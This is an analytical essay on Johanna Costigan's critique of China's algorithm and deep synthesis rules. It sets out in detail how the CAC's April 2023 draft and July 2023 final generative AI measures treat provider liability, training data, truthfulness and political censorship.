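# Johanna Costigan's analysis of China's 2023 generative AI measures

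## Costigan's view of China's AI rules in spring 2023

Johanna Costigan is a writer and researcher who covers China's technology policy and its technological rivalry with the United States. She is Editor-at-Large at DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, and has written for outlets including *Forbes*, *Foreign Policy* and *Nikkei Asia*. She also publishes a newsletter, *The Long Game*, where she was still covering China's AI rules in 2026.

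In 2023 China drew up rules for generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images on request. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 11 April (the Draft Measures) and the final text on 13 July (the Interim Measures). By then China already had two binding regulations on algorithms. The Asia Society paper *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn*, which gives Costigan's view that spring, is about those two regulations. Her published biographies do not name the paper. The evidence that she wrote it is that she was a researcher at the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis in March 2023, according to her Project Syndicate page. The paper dates from April 2023, since it mentions an open letter on AI that came out "late last month".

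### The regulator and the two earlier regulations

The CAC was created in 2014. It is part of the Communist Party's bureaucracy but also has a government identity, and its central task has always been controlling online content, writes Matt Sheehan (2024) in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a history of the rules written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The CAC later took on cybersecurity and data policy.

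China's AI rules are departmental regulations, which rank below the laws passed by the National People's Congress, the country's legislature. An agency like the CAC can issue them alone or with other departments. According to Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), neither the legislature nor the State Council, China's cabinet, took part in making the AI rules up to mid-2023. The lawyers McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024) explain that because departmental regulations have this lower rank, a company that breaches one can face civil or administrative penalties but does not directly incur criminal liability. They add that the wording tends to be broad, and that departments may call a joint rule "interim" when they have not settled which of them is responsible for what.

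Both earlier regulations also require companies to uphold the twelve core socialist values that the Communist Party set out in 2012. These include patriotism, harmony, and, as the party defines them, freedom and democracy.

The regulation on recommendation algorithms, which took effect on 1 March 2022, covers software that picks the next video in a feed, ranks search results or assigns orders to delivery riders. Companies must promote "mainstream" values and intervene manually when a list of trending topics strays from them. Users have the right to turn off recommendations, delete the tags an app has attached to them, and get an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their rights. Companies may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their profiles, and those that schedule workers by algorithm must protect pay and rest. The regulation also introduced algorithm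 filing. A company whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register the algorithm's details with the CAC within ten working days of launch and assess its security.

The second regulation, in force since 10 January 2023, deals with "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for text, images, audio and video that software generates or alters. Regulators were originally worried about deepfakes, but the definition includes text, so the regulation technically covered chatbots from the start. The timing was still poor, because regulators signed it on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

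### How Costigan sorts the clauses

Costigan approaches China's AI rules from an American debate over an open letter, whose more than 1,000 signatories wanted a pause in work on AI models more advanced than GPT-4. She thinks the letter offered far too little, and she sides with four of its critics, including the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who accused it of hype and wanted regulation to shape what companies were already doing. She is concerned with present harms, such as racism in the facial recognition that American police use and China's much more systematic use of the same technology against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. She does not expect companies to police themselves, since their own executives do not know how fast AI will develop.

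Costigan rates the European Union highest on AI regulation, for a draft AI Act that would ban some uses and fine offenders up to €30 million. She describes the United States as mostly spending money. The National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 promised "strategic public investments" without a legal or ethical framework, and the leaders of the Congressional AI Caucus presented research funding as a way to make AI ethical without showing how it would do so. Because China had rules in force, Costigan reads them clause by clause, but she warns that how the authorities will apply them is "unknowable by design".

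The clauses she would keep are mostly about deception and manipulation. Providers of deep synthesis must put conspicuous labels on synthetic dialogue, writing, voices and faces. They must also open channels for complaints and appeals, though she admits that nobody can predict what will happen to a complaint. Under the recommendation rules, companies may not push content to minors that could harm their health, must work against addiction, and may not register fake accounts or use algorithms to manipulate people. She likes the consent clause best, or at least thinks nearly everyone would welcome it. It is meant to ensure that people are told, and agree, before a user edits their face or voice. Her description of the clause as mandatory notification is a little generous, because the company need only prompt its user to notify the person and ask for consent. A user who ignores the prompt can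 still make the edit unless the company adds a check, which the clause she quotes does not require.

Costigan treats other clauses as instruments of control. Deep synthesis services must keep to the "correct political direction" and must not harm the nation's image. Recommendation services must spread "positive energy", which she calls one of Xi Jinping's favourite euphemisms for censorship. They also must not disrupt "economic and social order", a phrase broad enough to cover whatever officials want. Article 11 of the deep synthesis regulation requires providers to dispel rumours, keep records of them and report them to the authorities. Costigan connects this duty to a rumour-refutation platform that has operated under the CAC since 2018, and notes that what the party considers rumours includes accounts of past events that differ from the official version.

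Costigan's most useful observation is that vague offences and company liability together create what she calls a legal pathway for selective enforcement. The deep synthesis regulation makes the provider responsible for registering users, reviewing algorithms and examining ethics. It also forbids things that no provider can define in advance, such as "negative" content. A company that tries its best to comply may still be in breach, and officials can choose which company to pursue and when. Costigan also cites Huang Yiping, an economist at Peking University, who urged the leadership to drop slogans like "disorderly expansion of capital" and give technology companies narrower instructions, because broad ones invite "enlarged interpretations". She infers that companies over-comply to be safe.

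Costigan is slightly harsher on the drafters about "negative" content than the history warrants. Sheehan recounts that a CAC regulation of December 2019 had already sorted online content into positive, negative and illegal kinds and listed examples, so a compliance officer had something to consult. But officials wrote that list and interpret it, which was her point.

The useful rules are also harder to separate from the censorship than the paper's title suggests. The rules on labels and consent can stand alone in another country's law. Article 11 is difficult to split, because the same sentence contains a duty to act against fabricated videos and a duty to suppress inconvenient history. The clause on minors covers both their health and "conduct contrary to social mores". Costigan treats this mixing as deliberate, or at least convenient for the party.

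### Did Xi's patriarchal politics shape the wording?

Costigan goes further than most analysts in explaining the wording of the rules. She grants that China had practical reasons to regulate AI, but she attributes the precise language to Xi's determination to stop any rival centre of power from developing. She argues that he does this partly by making sure that "a culture of misogyny thrives". In her account, Xi rules as the father of the nation, telling the young how to live and tolerating no rival in that role.

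She supports this with examples from the preceding years. In September 2021 regulators banned "sissy men" from television. Later that year they restricted online fan groups, saying these encouraged extravagance and threatened "mainstream values". Costigan writes that "mainstream" can be understood here as code for "manly". She also cites a study by Clyde Yicheng Wang and Zifeng Chen on nationalism and patriarchy, which describes the response to Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba, on the day in 2014 when he became the richest person in Asia. His first post that day on the social network Weibo drew about 8,000 comments, and thousands of them called him "daddy". After Ma criticised the authorities in a speech, they stopped the $34 billion share offering of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate. Costigan suggests that Ma's standing as a rival father figure was part of the reason. She adds that the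 2022 party congress promoted no woman to the party's top body.

Costigan gets some details wrong. Ma spoke at a finance forum in Shanghai, whereas she says he gave a TED talk. The ride-hailing company Didi did list in New York, days before the CAC opened its investigation, although she says the authorities blocked its share offering too. These errors do not damage her argument much. A larger problem is that her evidence comes from television, fan clubs and the stock market, and she has to apply it to the algorithm rules by analogy.

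Sheehan worked in the opposite direction, starting with the finished regulations and tracing their terms and clauses back through state media, official documents and conversations with people who had advised on the drafting. Xi hardly appears in his findings.

The demand for "mainstream" values, for instance, grew out of a dispute over news. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told the magazine *Caijing* that his news app Toutiao should not teach its users values and did not need an editor-in-chief. The party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, replied that month that an age of algorithms needed editors more than ever. After further attacks, the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks in April 2018. For decades the party had been able to hold a person responsible for the choice of a headline, but Toutiao had given that choice to software.

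Other clauses originated outside the state. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described delivery riders who ran red lights to meet deadlines set by an algorithm. The article, which drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists, caused a public outcry, and advisers on the recommendation rules told Sheehan that it prompted the protections for workers. Tencent promoted the new term "deep synthesis" in a May 2020 report because "deepfake" made the whole industry sound criminal. The term had never appeared in state media before then. The concern about people's faces dates to 2019, when a video that put one actress's face on another's body went viral and, a few months later, the face-swapping app Zao alarmed the public. The CAC has few technical experts of its own and may consult more than a hundred outside specialists on a single regulation.

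Sheehan acknowledges gaps in this history, and calls it a mystery how Tencent's term got into the draft. The party's top leadership was also involved. In December 2020 the Central Committee named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among the problems that new rules should address, although Sheehan reads this as a success for the CAC, which had pushed both topics up to the leadership.

Costigan's and Sheehan's accounts of Xi's role overlap more than they first seem to. Sheehan lists decisions that Xi made personally, including two that Costigan also cites, the cancellation of Ant's offering and the crackdown on private tutoring. He saw no sign that Xi had intervened in the AI rules in the same way. State media did not describe Xi as directing them, as they often do with other policies, and the texts lack the hard line on difficult trade-offs that usually marks his intervention. Sheehan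 concludes that Xi sets the "direction of travel" and leaves the details to others. He infers this from a lack of evidence, and his conclusion covers the period up to mid-2023. Xi has since spoken about AI at length, most visibly in his July 2026 keynote on global AI governance in Shanghai, which Warwick Powell discusses in *What Does Xi Jinping's Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?* But a speech to diplomats and executives does not show that Xi edits provisions such as Article 11.

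Sheehan better explains where particular clauses came from. His explanation accounts for the delivery riders, whom Costigan does not mention, and for "mainstream" values without appealing to manliness. None of the clauses Costigan quotes refers to men or women, and she makes the link between fan clubs and algorithms herself. Her account better captures the atmosphere in which the rules were written and read. Officials under Xi draft in the moral vocabulary of his era, which is how "positive energy" ends up in a software regulation, and an executive who had watched what happened to Ma would read a vague prohibition carefully. Later research also counts against the idea of simple command from above. Daniela Stockmann and Ting Luo describe companies like Tencent and Alibaba as essential partners of the state. Their book, *Governing Digital China*, is the subject of Justin Hendrix's interview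 *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* (2026).

Costigan and Sheehan agree on the main limit of the rules. Costigan finds it hypocritical that companies may not use fake accounts while the government floods platforms with bots to bury news of protests. Sheehan makes the broader point that Chinese citizens get real protection against companies but no such protection against the party-state.

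### What she wanted Washington to do

Costigan recommends that the United States compete with China on regulation as well as technology, adopting the kinds of protection that a liberal democracy can use without the moral supervision. She warns that if Washington writes no rules, criticism of China's rules will be easy to dismiss, and the Chinese Communist Party may take a leading role in setting ethical standards for AI worldwide.

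Beijing was hardly racing to lead in AI governance, though. Sheehan found that such leadership was a "nice-to-have" for Chinese officials and did not drive the rules. A country seeking international prestige would not have started with recommendation algorithms, which barely figured in the global debate. Chinese policy analysts had also hoped to watch the European AI Act first and learn from it. Costigan partly concedes the point when she writes that the careers of most Chinese officials depend more on domestic control than on beating the United States. Her advice does not depend on there being a race, since the merits of labeling deepfakes are the same whatever Beijing intends.

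Her claim that the Chinese rules are "prudent and enforceable" is less well supported. She had no record of enforcement to cite, and the deep synthesis regulation was three months old. The CAC's early meetings with companies gave reason for doubt, because its officials understood so little of the technology that ByteDance's representatives had to explain their algorithms in metaphors, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sheehan cites. Costigan also does not discuss the algorithm filing, which gave the CAC a way to look inside companies' systems and which Sheehan considers the most consequential part of the two regulations.

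The Asia Society paper does not discuss the Draft Measures, which the CAC published that same April. It mentions large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mainly as a reason to regulate, and the closest it comes to a rule for them is the deep synthesis regulation. The CAC had already decided that this regulation was not enough. Labels help viewers who might mistake a faked video for a real one, but they do little about what a chatbot writes or the data used to train it, and the regulation did not cover offline services.

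## The April 2023 draft: content rules and duties of providers

A search found nothing published by Costigan about the Draft Measures. Her argument about the two earlier regulations fits much of the draft, but that is an inference from her paper, and she may not agree.

The CAC took comments on the draft until 10 May 2023. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated all 21 articles in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. DigiChina's forum *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?* collected reactions from ten contributors, not including Costigan. Sheehan pointed out there that the draft had almost the same scope as the deep synthesis regulation, with "code" replacing "virtual scenes" in the list of outputs. He thought the CAC wrote the draft because tens of millions of people were now using chatbots.

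### Who had to comply

In the English translation, Article 2 applies the rules to the "research, development, and use" of generative AI products and to the provision of services to the public in mainland China. Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University and on OpenAI's board, wrote in the DigiChina forum that it would be unusual to hold researchers to such standards, and that the other articles address only providers. The Chinese sentence allows a narrower reading, roughly "those who develop or use generative AI products to serve the public". On that reading, a laboratory that did not offer its model to the public had no duties under the draft. The final text removed the doubt by exempting work on models that are not offered to the public.

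The meaning of "the public" was unclear too. Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, lawyers at Covington & Burling, could not tell whether it meant only consumers, which would exclude services sold to businesses. They also could not tell whether foreign companies not targeting the Chinese market had to comply.

Article 5 makes the provider responsible as the "producer" of whatever its system generates, even when it only offers a programming interface that lets another company's software send prompts to the model and receive answers. If a travel agency built a booking assistant on Baidu's model, Baidu would be responsible for everything the assistant wrote, including mistakes caused by the agency's instructions. Toner called the rule "appealingly simple", since European policymakers had been puzzling over the same question for months, but she doubted that it would work. She argued that the original developer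 can fix some problems but does not control how its client designs an app or restricts users. Luo and Dan thought the term "provider" seemed to cover companies at both levels, so the travel agency might have been liable as well.

Rogier Creemers, who teaches modern Chinese studies at Leiden, found none of this surprising. He wrote that the CAC has been issuing similar rules for online content since 2014, and that holding large service providers liable was familiar too. But Article 5 treats the company as the author of the generated content, unlike a social network, which is responsible for posts that other people wrote.

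### What a chatbot was allowed to write

Article 4 requires generated content to reflect the core socialist values. Content must not contain subversion of state power, incitement to separatism, terrorism or extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography, false information, or anything that "may upset economic order or social order". Costigan had already objected to nearly the same phrase in the recommendation rules. The word "may" makes the draft's version even looser, because content can break the rule without having disturbed anything.

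Creemers noted that the list of banned content, like the rules on liability and security, echoed earlier internet regulation. Three days after the draft came out, Zhang (2023) wrote in *China's New AI Regulations* that the clause was perhaps emblematic of the CAC's approach. The clause also drew the most attention.

The duty to reflect the values is harder to apply than the bans. An engineer can guess what incitement to separatism looks like, but it is much less obvious how a recipe or a piece of code should reflect patriotism, or whether avoiding offence is enough. The Diplomat (2025) later made a similar complaint, that such a lofty and open concept was difficult to train a model on. Regulators eventually turned to technical standards to clarify the duty.

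Article 4 also makes less political demands. Providers must take steps against discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data, build and improve models, and run the service. This covers discrimination by race, ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age and profession. Article 12 adds that a provider may not generate discriminatory content based on who the user is. Other clauses protect privacy, reputation, people's likenesses and intellectual property, and forbid companies from using their advantages in data or algorithms to compete unfairly.

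Given her concern about racism in facial recognition, Costigan would probably have kept the discrimination clauses. But they would not have covered the surveillance of Uyghurs, the case that troubled her most. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) observed that the draft placed requirements on private companies but not on the government's own use of AI. Carnegie also saw principles often associated with democracy alongside tighter state control, as Costigan had in the earlier regulations.

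### Before launch

Article 6 required providers to submit a security assessment to the CAC and complete the algorithm filing before opening a service to the public. Both procedures came from earlier regulations, and Sheehan said this was why the CAC could produce a draft so quickly. He saw the filing system as a tool that regulators could reuse in each new set of rules. But the draft made the filing requirement stricter. It removed the grace period after launch and, as worded, covered every generative AI service for the public, whatever its influence on opinion.

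Article 7 makes providers responsible for the legality of their training data sources. The data must not contain material that infringes intellectual property, and using personal information requires the consent of the person concerned or another legal basis. Providers must also "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". If they use manual data labeling, Article 8 requires them to give labelers clear written rules, train them, and spot-check their work.

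Toner saw this as one of the draft's biggest departures from the deep synthesis regulation, which barely covered training data. Developers train models on text copied from billions of web pages, which nobody can check for accuracy one by one, and the copyright status of much of it is unclear. Toner thought the clause might push Chinese teams to build better filters, which could even become an advantage, but she considered it more likely that they would struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep up with foreign competitors. Her forecast depended on the CAC keeping the clause as written and enforcing it. Zhang relays the technology writer Kevin Xu's suggestion that "diversity" may be vague on purpose.

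### After launch

The remaining duties cover how providers run the service. Providers must check users' real identities (Article 9), guard against over-reliance and addiction (Article 10), and label synthetic images and video, as the deep synthesis regulation already required (Article 16). They must also handle complaints and stop generating content that violates someone's rights or the rules (Article 13).

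Article 11 bars companies from profiling users based on what they type, sharing their input with others, or illegally keeping input that could reveal who they are. This gave users stronger protection against companies than most chatbot users had anywhere in 2023, but it is in tension with the identity check, which ensures that the company knows who is typing. Other laws and regulations can also override the article, so it would not have stopped the authorities from using their powers under those laws to obtain a conversation.

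Caroline Meinhardt, a DigiChina student editor, saw a practical problem in the right to have personal information corrected or deleted. Once a company has trained a model, traces of a person's data are spread across the model's numerical settings and cannot be deleted like a row in a database. Meinhardt asked how companies could commit to such changes even in the pool of training data. She also read Article 17 as requiring companies to tell users about the sources and characteristics of that data, but the article does not say who must receive the information. It says providers must supply information that could affect users' trust "in accordance with the requirements" of the regulators. This includes the size and quality of the training data, the rules for human labelling, and the underlying algorithms, so the CAC could have used the article to examine how a system worked even if users learned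 little.

Users and providers were also meant to monitor each other. Article 18 allowed users to report forbidden answers to the authorities. Article 19 required providers to suspend or end service to users they found writing malware, producing spam or violating "social virtue".

When a system generates a banned answer, Article 15 requires the provider to filter the content and, within three months, prevent the system from generating it again through further training or similar methods. The CAC dropped this deadline from the final text, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023).

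### Why truth and censorship were hard to engineer

Article 4 also requires generated content to be "true and accurate". This is difficult because no step in training a language model or generating text with it compares the finished sentence with the facts. Given some text, the model calculates a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers set the probabilities in training, by having the model predict the next word in a very large body of text and adjusting it each time to reduce the error.

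A language model's most likely answer is usually true when its training text on the subject is plentiful and mostly accurate. With little text to draw on, the model may invent the title of a journal article, because the invented title looks as plausible as a real one. Accurate training data reduces such errors but does not eliminate them, since a model can combine true statements into a false one. A provider could therefore comply fully with Article 7 and still breach Article 4. In an endnote to her Asia Society paper, Costigan describes language models as analysing text statistically to "predict" the "right" next word (her quotation marks).

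In the DigiChina forum, Kimball Chen, another student editor, argued against the truth requirement. He wrote that models learn patterns from sources that contain both accurate and inaccurate information. He expected the clause to discourage companies from releasing products and to make them spend more than Western rivals on moderating data and output. He also objected that the draft did not define truth. An answer can mislead by omission even if every sentence is correct, and Chen could not tell whether truth included completeness. Sheehan was more sympathetic to the requirement, which he thought made sense for language models but not for images. The two views are compatible, because accuracy is a reasonable thing to want from a chatbot even though no company could guarantee it in 2023.

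Censorship was another difficulty. China's older system relied heavily on software that searched for forbidden terms in text such as search queries and emails. Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote that this approach "will not work with generative AI models". A user can ask about the Tiananmen crackdown without naming the place or the year, and the model can answer without using any forbidden term. Adding more terms to catch such answers would also block harmless questions, such as those about Tiananmen Square's opening hours.

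Triolo overstated the point when he said the censors had no ability to monitor and block output. The provider runs the model on its own computers and can scan each answer before the user sees it, and Article 15 mentions content filtering as an ordinary measure. But a filter that looks for words doesn't detect an answer's meaning, which is presumably why the article also requires retraining.

That moved censorship into the development of the model. Seaton Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations said a company could train on text already filtered by China's internet controls, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to favour the kinds rated highly. Either method would need more staff or specialised software. Neither guarantees that the model will avoid an unwanted answer, because training only makes the answer less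 likely, and rephrasing the question may still produce it. Triolo added a commercial concern that overly heavy guardrails would make answers predictable and dull.

Creemers expected companies to adapt by building narrower products. Baidu had announced partnerships with car and appliance makers for its chatbot Ernie, and people rarely raise political questions with such products. He also foresaw government-supported uses in health care and education in rural areas short of doctors and teachers. Zac Haluza, an associate editor at DigiChina, similarly thought that developers might aim for regulatory "safe zones" such as industrial and administrative software. On this view, the content rules would affect which products companies built more than they would slow the industry.

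### Selective enforcement and the draft

The draft would have strengthened Costigan's case about selective enforcement. The deep synthesis regulation left careful companies unsure whether they were complying. Under a literal reading of the draft's Article 4, every chatbot company would eventually have broken the rules, because its model would sooner or later write something false, so the CAC would always have had a breach to cite.

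Costigan's objection to the clause on "rumours" could also be made against the truth requirement. A chatbot's accurate description of the Tiananmen crackdown would be "true" in the ordinary sense but would break the ban on subversion, at least as officials would interpret it. The draft has no rule for such a conflict, though a rule would hardly be necessary if the same officials decide what is true.

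The penalties partly fit this reading. Where no existing law sets a punishment, Article 20 starts with warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the violation. A company that refuses to comply, or whose violation is serious, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $15,000 at the time) and an order to suspend or end its service. The fine is trivial for Baidu or Alibaba, but losing the service would be a significant penalty. Meinhardt saw the privacy rules alone as a powerful way to shut products down.

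On the other hand, a regulator that wanted only a pretext would not have needed Article 15, which provides for banned answers by giving the company three months to deal with them. The truth clause also calls for preventive "measures". The CAC may have written down the result it wanted before it knew what the technology could do. Triolo doubted that the CAC's content officials had the expertise to judge algorithms. He expected the rules to act mainly as a deterrent at first, pressing more than 20 Chinese developers to find their own ways of keeping their models within the rules.

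## The July 2023 final rules: what changed and what it shows about Beijing's priorities

The CAC approved the final version on 23 May 2023, 13 days after the comment period closed, but it appeared only in July, co-signed by six other agencies. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The final text has 24 articles, three more than the draft, and changes the content of many that it kept.

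Companies and lawyers had lobbied for changes. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and several other companies among those whose comments seem to have shaped the revision, along with research institutes tied to the industry ministry. These are the main differences:

| Subject | Draft Measures (April) | Interim Measures (July) |
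|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services to the public; status of research unclear | Services to the public; research and in-house use exempt |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Provider takes effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Provider ensures accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Provider takes effective measures to improve them |
| Banned answers | Filter, and prevent repetition within three months | Stop and remove promptly, correct the model, report to regulators |
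| Assessment and filing | Every public service, before launch | Public services that can sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Users | Real-name check; no profiling | Neither rule |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Up to suspension or termination, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Up to suspension; no fine |
| Issuing bodies | CAC | CAC and six other agencies |

### Narrower scope and softer duties

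Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. This express exemption is new, but the draft already had the words "to the public", which The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* treats as an addition. A bank that gives its staff an internal chatbot is now outside these rules, although Sun and Zeng note that the deep synthesis regulation has no such limit and may still apply.

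The exemption leaves unclear who counts as the public. Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account that supported exempting models that one organisation supplies to another. Abiri and Huang (2023) read the term more broadly in *A Red Flag?*, a note in the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. They argue that "the public" in Chinese criminal and administrative law can include businesses, provided the users are not fixed in advance. On that view, a model for sale to any company that signs up is a public service.

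Article 20 of the final rules, which has no counterpart in the draft, lets the CAC have other bodies block foreign services that break the rules. ChatGPT did not accept registrations from China, but sellers on the shopping site Taobao offered logins soon after its release.

The final rules replaced the duty to produce "true and accurate" output with a duty to take "effective measures", suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable. Article 7 likewise replaced the guarantee about training data with a duty to take measures to improve it. Abiri and Huang describe a seminar on the draft where Chinese legal scholars had pressed for similar changes. Xu Ke argued that training data does not directly determine a given answer, so controlling the data would not guarantee accurate output. Wang Liming, one of the drafters of China's civil code, wanted to reduce providers' liability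 for flaws that the technology could not avoid, borrowing from the rules on medical liability.

The final text contains no such exemption, and lawyers disagree about how much the new wording helps. Angela Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it replaces strict liability with something closer to negligence, so that a provider who took proper care has complied. Abiri and Huang had argued that Chinese law usually judges whether measures are "effective" by their results. They cite the noise pollution law, which requires effective measures to reduce noise, but no case in which anyone applied the test. Even if they are right, the change is large, because Article 4 now calls for improvement, and a chatbot can improve considerably while still sometimes citing journal articles that don't exist.

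Article 7 now also requires that any foundation models providers use, the large general models on which companies build their own products, come from lawful sources. A start-up that adapts someone else's model therefore has to know where it came from. The article forbids copyright infringement but, as Zhang notes, does not say what counts as infringement when a company trains a model on other people's work. She interprets this omission as leaving the question to later courts and legislators.

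### Political content

The final rules did not soften the bans on political content in the same way. Article 4 forbids separatist and subversive content outright, rather than requiring providers to take effective measures against it or reduce it over time.

The final rules tightened some of the draft's wording and loosened some. The draft required generated content to "reflect" the core socialist values, which left it unclear how something like a recipe could comply. The final text requires the provision and use of the service to "uphold" those values, which no longer seems to require every sentence to express them. The list of banned content now refers to material that laws and administrative regulations already prohibit. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, translate one item as "false and harmful information", where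 the draft had banned false information of any kind, so a harmless mistake about a film's release date would probably not be covered.

The final rules drop the draft's loosest phrase, about content that "may upset economic order or social order", and instead ban undermining "social stability" and harming the nation's image. Costigan had objected to both the economic-order phrase and the national-image clause in the earlier regulations, so by her standards the change was little improvement.

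Article 4 now covers users of a service as well as its providers. A user who asks for banned text may therefore be in breach, but the penalties in Article 21 apply only to providers, so any punishment of the user would have to come from another law.

Providers remain responsible for the content their systems generate, including through a programming interface. The draft called them producers of "generated content", a new, undefined term. Article 9 calls them producers of "online information content", a category from the CAC's 2019 regulation on positive, negative and illegal material. Abiri and Huang think the change clarifies the limits of a provider's responsibility. Sun and Zeng are less sure, because the 2019 regulation covered people and organisations that create and publish their own material, whereas a chatbot's users prompt its answers. Providers must now sign service agreements with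 their users, which can set out each side's duties to the other but don't remove the provider's responsibility to the state. The text also doesn't divide responsibility between a model's developer and a client that builds an app on it.

The final rules still require a security assessment and algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Abiri and Huang suggest that a tool useful only for planning trips might be exempt. Jia and Wang note that the article no longer says a provider must complete these steps before launch. Zhang nevertheless treats them as a licence to enter the market, and the CAC's first approvals that summer support her description more than the text does.

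### One banned answer under both texts

If a Chinese company's public chatbot wrote an essay in favour of Taiwan's independence at a user's request, officials would call the essay incitement to separatism, which both the draft and final rules ban.

Under the draft, the company should already have submitted a security assessment and filed its algorithm. It is responsible for the essay as its producer. Once it learns of the essay, Article 13 requires it to stop generating such content and limit the harm. Article 15 requires it to filter the content and, within three months, retrain the model or use similar methods to keep it from generating such content again. The user may report the essay to the authorities, but no article in the draft requires the company to report itself. If the company finds that the user broke the law or offended "social virtue", it must suspend or end that user's service.

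Under the final text, the company still needs the assessment and the filing, because a general chatbot can influence opinion, and it remains responsible as the producer. Article 14 requires it to promptly stop generating and transmitting the essay and to remove it. The company must then correct the problem, for instance by retraining the model, and report the matter to the regulators. The article sets no deadline for the correction to work. If the company finds the user engaging in illegal activity, it may warn the user or restrict functions instead of suspending service, but it must also keep the records and report the user's conduct.

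Some commentary understates how much of the duty remains. The China Project writes that retraining is now only one way to fix a model, but the draft also allowed other methods. Sun and Zeng write that a provider need only stop, remove and report, which omits the requirement to correct. The final text is easier for the company's engineers to comply with, because the draft in effect required them to guarantee that the problem would not recur. But the regulator now gets a report on both the company's failure and the user's conduct. The closest precedent for this reporting is the clause on "rumours" that Costigan singled out in the deep synthesis regulation.

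If the company then refuses to correct the problem, regulators first apply existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law, which have their own penalties. Where those laws set no penalty, the Interim Measures apply, but they no longer provide for a fine or permanent closure. Regulators can still suspend the service, and Article 21 does not specify for how long.

### Development clauses and six more agencies

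The final text supports innovation in three articles, up from one sentence in the draft. Article 3 places "equal emphasis on development and security". Article 5 encourages companies, universities and industry associations to work together on data, applications and risk prevention. Article 6 promotes shared computing resources, public platforms for training data and the orderly opening of government data. It also adds chips to the draft's list of "secure and reliable" products that companies should adopt.

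These clauses address shortages of chips and data. American export controls had restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips since October 2022, and The China Project mentions the scarcity of Chinese-language data online. But the clauses use the verbs "encourage", "support" and "promote". None of the three articles names a budget or a deadline, and a start-up short of chips could not use Article 6 to obtain any.

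Article 3 also provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision, graded by type of service. This is meant to let officials concentrate on risky uses while other services launch with few formalities. According to The China Project, China already graded data, algorithms and internet platforms this way, and the city of Shenzhen had proposed the same for AI. Article 16 of the Interim Measures leaves the grades to be defined in later rules from the ministries, so in July 2023 the only working distinction was Article 17's, between services that could sway public opinion and the rest.

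Six agencies joined the CAC in issuing the text: the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy; the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security; and the broadcasting regulator. The preamble also added the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which the science ministry mainly oversees, to its list of laws. Zhang sees the planning commission and the science and industry ministries, which had all promoted AI for years, as a counterweight to the CAC. She reads the final text as a compromise, reached after "intense negotiations", that favored the advocates of development.

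That is plausible, but Zhang infers the negotiations from the result, and no account of them has become public. The China Project finds further evidence in the order of the signatories, which puts the planning commission and the science ministry before the police. But the education ministry also comes before the science ministry, so the order may just follow protocol. Two of the new signatories, the police and the broadcasting regulator, have no obvious interest in lighter regulation. Zhang also says the text is meant to mark out each ministry's responsibilities, but Article 16 only requires them to act within their "respective duties", which does not change the boundaries between them.

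### What happened to the clauses Costigan would have kept

In her Asia Society paper, published before the final text, Costigan valued the rules in the earlier regulations that protect people from companies and disliked those that police what people may read. The July revision eased the burden on companies partly by cutting rules of the kind she valued.

The final rules drop the draft's ban on profiling users from what they type. The draft also barred providers from passing a user's input to others unless another law said otherwise, while the final rules bar them only from doing so "illegally". The duty to prevent over-reliance and addiction now covers only minors. Article 17 of the draft mentioned information that could affect users' trust, but its successor, Article 19, covers only cooperation with inspectors. Zhang concludes that the Interim Measures offer the Chinese public little protection.

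Costigan is a little too severe. Under the final rules, companies may no longer collect unnecessary personal information, and they must publish how they handle complaints and how long a reply will take. The rules also add health to the grounds on which a system may not discriminate, and require inspectors to keep the trade secrets and personal information they see confidential. Abiri and Huang call the removal of the real-name check a clear win for privacy. The win may be smaller, because the draft had presented the check as an application of the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force.

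Costigan's worry about selective enforcement applies less under the final rules, because a chatbot's factual mistake no longer automatically puts its provider in violation. But no provider can be certain that its model will never produce something that officials decide harms the nation's image.

Zhang argues that vague law also lets officials be selectively lenient, a point Costigan's paper does not develop. Her example is the offshore structure through which nearly all Chinese technology companies raised foreign money despite limits on foreign ownership. A 2015 draft law would have tightened control of these structures, but the final 2019 law left the subject out, and investors took the omission as permission. Zhang thinks the July 2023 deletions worked the same way, as a message to companies, regulators and courts about how strict to be. But a company that relies on such a message has no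 right to the leniency, and officials can withdraw it without changing the text.

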